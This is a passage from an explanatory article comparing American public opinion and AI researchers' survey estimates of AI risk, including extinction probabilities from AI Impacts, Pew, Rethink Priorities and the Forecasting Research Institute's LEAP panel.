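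AI also ranks low as a political issue. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. In the same poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. This included 25% of all voters who left AI out of their top two issues and only about 2% who included it. Roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction was likely therefore ranked AI as a top issue, hardly more than among everyone else.

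The phrase "don't care" in Jain's headline overstates this evidence. Voters could pick only two issues, so someone who cared a lot about AI could still have chosen the cost of living and health care. Others may think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can prevent it. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

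The April 2023 survey offers some support for this. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. It suggested that harms such as job losses may be easier to imagine. Daily worry also changed little that spring, despite heavy news coverage. In June, 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all, compared with 72% in April. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

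Jain expects opinion to move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but it wasn't clear how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The Argument finished its interviews before the Hugging Face incident and the warnings of September 2026, so voters may well rank AI higher among their concerns now.

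## How the public's answers compare with those of AI experts

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than other Americans, but they don't rule out disaster. In the best-known survey that asked AI researchers for a probability, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

### Pew's survey of both groups

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares answers to the same questions from 5,410 adults in Pew's standing panel, surveyed August 12–18, 2024, and 1,013 experts, surveyed between August 14 and October 31. To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and looked up email addresses for those living in the United States. The experts had to confirm that their work related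 to AI. Nobody has definitive figures on the makeup of the profession, so Pew did not weight the experts' answers, and the results describe only those who replied.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
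| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Want more personal control over AI | 57% | 55% |

The public and AI experts differed most over whether AI will do good. They were about equally worried about inaccurate information and bias, and only about one in ten in each group expected AI to be good for elections. Both groups also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

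The experts disagreed with one another. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36% of the women did. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same Pew report, compares how worried the public and AI experts were about job losses, weaker human connection, inaccurate information, impersonation, misuse of personal data, bias, and people not understanding what AI can do. The list does not include extinction or loss of control.

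Pew's September 2025 report covers only the public, so it doesn't provide a comparison with experts. In it, Kennedy and colleagues classify 11% of the reasons for rating AI's risks high under crime and other malicious uses, separately from replies about lost skills, false information and control. They don't describe extinction as a separate theme, though some people whose replies they classified under control may have had it in mind.

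Pew's comparison therefore can't show whether experts fear extinction or loss of control less than the public does. An engineer could be excited about AI in daily life, expect it to be good for the country over the next 20 years, and still think a much more powerful system might later escape control.

### What researchers name as their biggest worry

In the summer of 2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in 92 countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will share human values and stay under human control. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%).

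These figures are similar to Pew's for the public. About one in ten American adults rated AI's risks high and gave a reason related to controlling it. Among the researchers, at most 7% mentioned existential risk or control, since one answer could count under both. Pew's category also included complaints about slow lawmakers, and adding the researchers' answers about regulation (4.0%) would raise their total to as much as 11%. The comparison is rough, because only a quarter of the researchers worked in the United States and the questions differed, but it doesn't suggest that loss of control comes to mind much more often for the public than for researchers.

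O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but the rest may still think it possible. Someone who gave it a 5% chance could easily name misinformation as the bigger worry, because it is already happening.

### Researchers' probability estimates

The best-known attempt to get probabilities from researchers is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

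Each researcher received one of three similar questions about extinction, chosen at random. The basic version asked how likely further progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another version added a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%. The third asked how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

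The version of the question about control covers only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its median should be no higher than the basic version's. YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked the public about the end of humanity, and naming a cause may affect experts in the same way. But people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

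The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. Grace and colleagues report that 38% to 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and point out that the group focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a broader complaint that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts people from harms such as discrimination.

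A more specific worry is that researchers who fear extinction were more likely to take part. Grace (2025) replies in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so it is very unlikely that researchers already committed to that fear produced the result. Nobody knows how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered, but most of them had no obvious way to tell that the survey covered extinction.

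Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon".

### A public and an expert estimate side by side

The closest public equivalent is Rethink Priorities' survey from four months earlier.

| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 |
| Event | Human extinction caused by AI | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI |
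| Time limit | By 2100 | None |
| People who answered | 2,407 | 1,321 |
| Median | 15% | 5% |
| Mean | 26% | 16.2% |

The public's median is three times the researchers', even though the researchers were asked about a broader event. Their question also included a permanent loss of control that humanity survived, and it covered events after 2100. These differences should make the researchers' figure higher if both groups have the same beliefs, so they can't explain the gap.

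The answer format might explain why the public's mean is higher than the experts'. Both groups answered in numbers, but researchers work with probabilities and most people don't. Some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea. If one in five adults did that and would otherwise have said something close to zero, it would add about ten points to the public's mean, which is the whole difference. The public also seemed much less worried in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, which offered words instead of numbers.

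The samples also differ. Rethink Priorities adjusted its figures to represent all American adults, whereas AI Impacts heard from a minority of researchers around the world. I conclude only that the public's estimates were probably no lower than the researchers' in 2023.

### Newer forecasts from both groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the American public, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 for the panel as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

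The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public from May 19 to June 10. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

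The public's 35% is hard to reconcile with other polls. In October 2025, 53% of adults told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. If "likely" meant more likely than not, the median probability of AI killing at least 50 people by 2050 should be above 50%, unless people expected the destruction to come later. Part of the explanation is that most of LEAP's public panelists were especially engaged in earlier research, although the institute reweights them to match the population. They also give numbers, while Yahoo/YouGov's respondents chose between verbal descriptions of likelihood.

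LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI caused more than 10% of the world's population to die within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives no public forecast for this event, which differs from extinction because up to 90% of humanity could survive it.

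Other experts have given much higher probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 international experts on 24 types of risk from AI. They gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if AI developers and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. The risks surely overlap, which would lower that figure, but it is still difficult to reconcile with LEAP, whose experts gave a 62% chance of a catastrophe even though it had to kill only 50 people and had another 20 years to happen.

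The LEAP panel's forecasts of dates complicate the comparison further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030. The public's median was 2037. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, about half of adults expected superhuman AI within five years, which would be sooner than many experts expect it. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and their median date, if that happens, was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is demanding and includes outperforming 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasts also depend on what other panelists will accept, so a forecaster who expects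 colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date.

### How experts can be optimistic and still fear a catastrophe

Respondents who are asked whether AI's effect will be positive have to judge the overall or most likely result. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI makes life much better, a 15% chance that it changes little, and a 5% chance that it ends in extinction. That researcher would tell Pew that the effect will be positive, but could still consider that risk of extinction intolerable.

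LEAP's results follow this pattern. Its experts estimated that if AI progresses rapidly, there is a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe by 2100 on the scale of the worst wars and plagues. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports forecasts that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The public was more likely to be skeptical of AI (25% against 10%). In the O'Donovan survey, fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in 2023. Both groups picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms.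 Much of the gap in optimism therefore seems to come from the public expecting fewer benefits, rather than from experts seeing fewer dangers.

### The audience of a talk on extinction

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote. Soares and the event's moderator, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

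The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range afterwards, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Kestin and Soares compare the audience's starting median with the 5% from the 2023 survey of researchers. But they had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates.

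An audience like this doesn't represent the public, because people who think the idea is silly are unlikely to spend an evening hearing about it. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70% of voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The change during the evening is more informative than the starting level, since the same people answered twice. But some may have given higher estimates because they felt it was expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

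### Do experts know more, or do they have a stake?

Experts may be more optimistic because they understand AI better and have seen more of what it can do. But knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily mean knowing how it will affect society, and even on technical progress LEAP's experts did only slightly better than the public. In spring 2026, they forecast that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% success, while the public forecast 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the AI evaluator METR reported that a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

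Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make the public less afraid of extinction either. In late 2024, people who told YouGov they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned about it than other Americans. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, so this is weak evidence about what experts would think.

The other explanation is that experts have a stake in AI. Three-quarters of Pew's experts expected to benefit from it personally, and those who worked for companies trusted companies more. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. People who dislike AI are also less likely to choose a career in it.

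Self-interest doesn't fully explain the gap between experts and the public, however, since Pew's experts were at least as worried as the public about inaccurate information and bias, which people protecting their industry would have reason to play down. The shortage of women in the field doesn't account for much of the gap either. If half of Pew's experts had been women, about 50% instead of 56% would have expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

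A stake in AI should incline researchers to give extinction a low probability. This could help explain why their median was below the public's in 2023, but not why so many of them put the chance at 10% or more.
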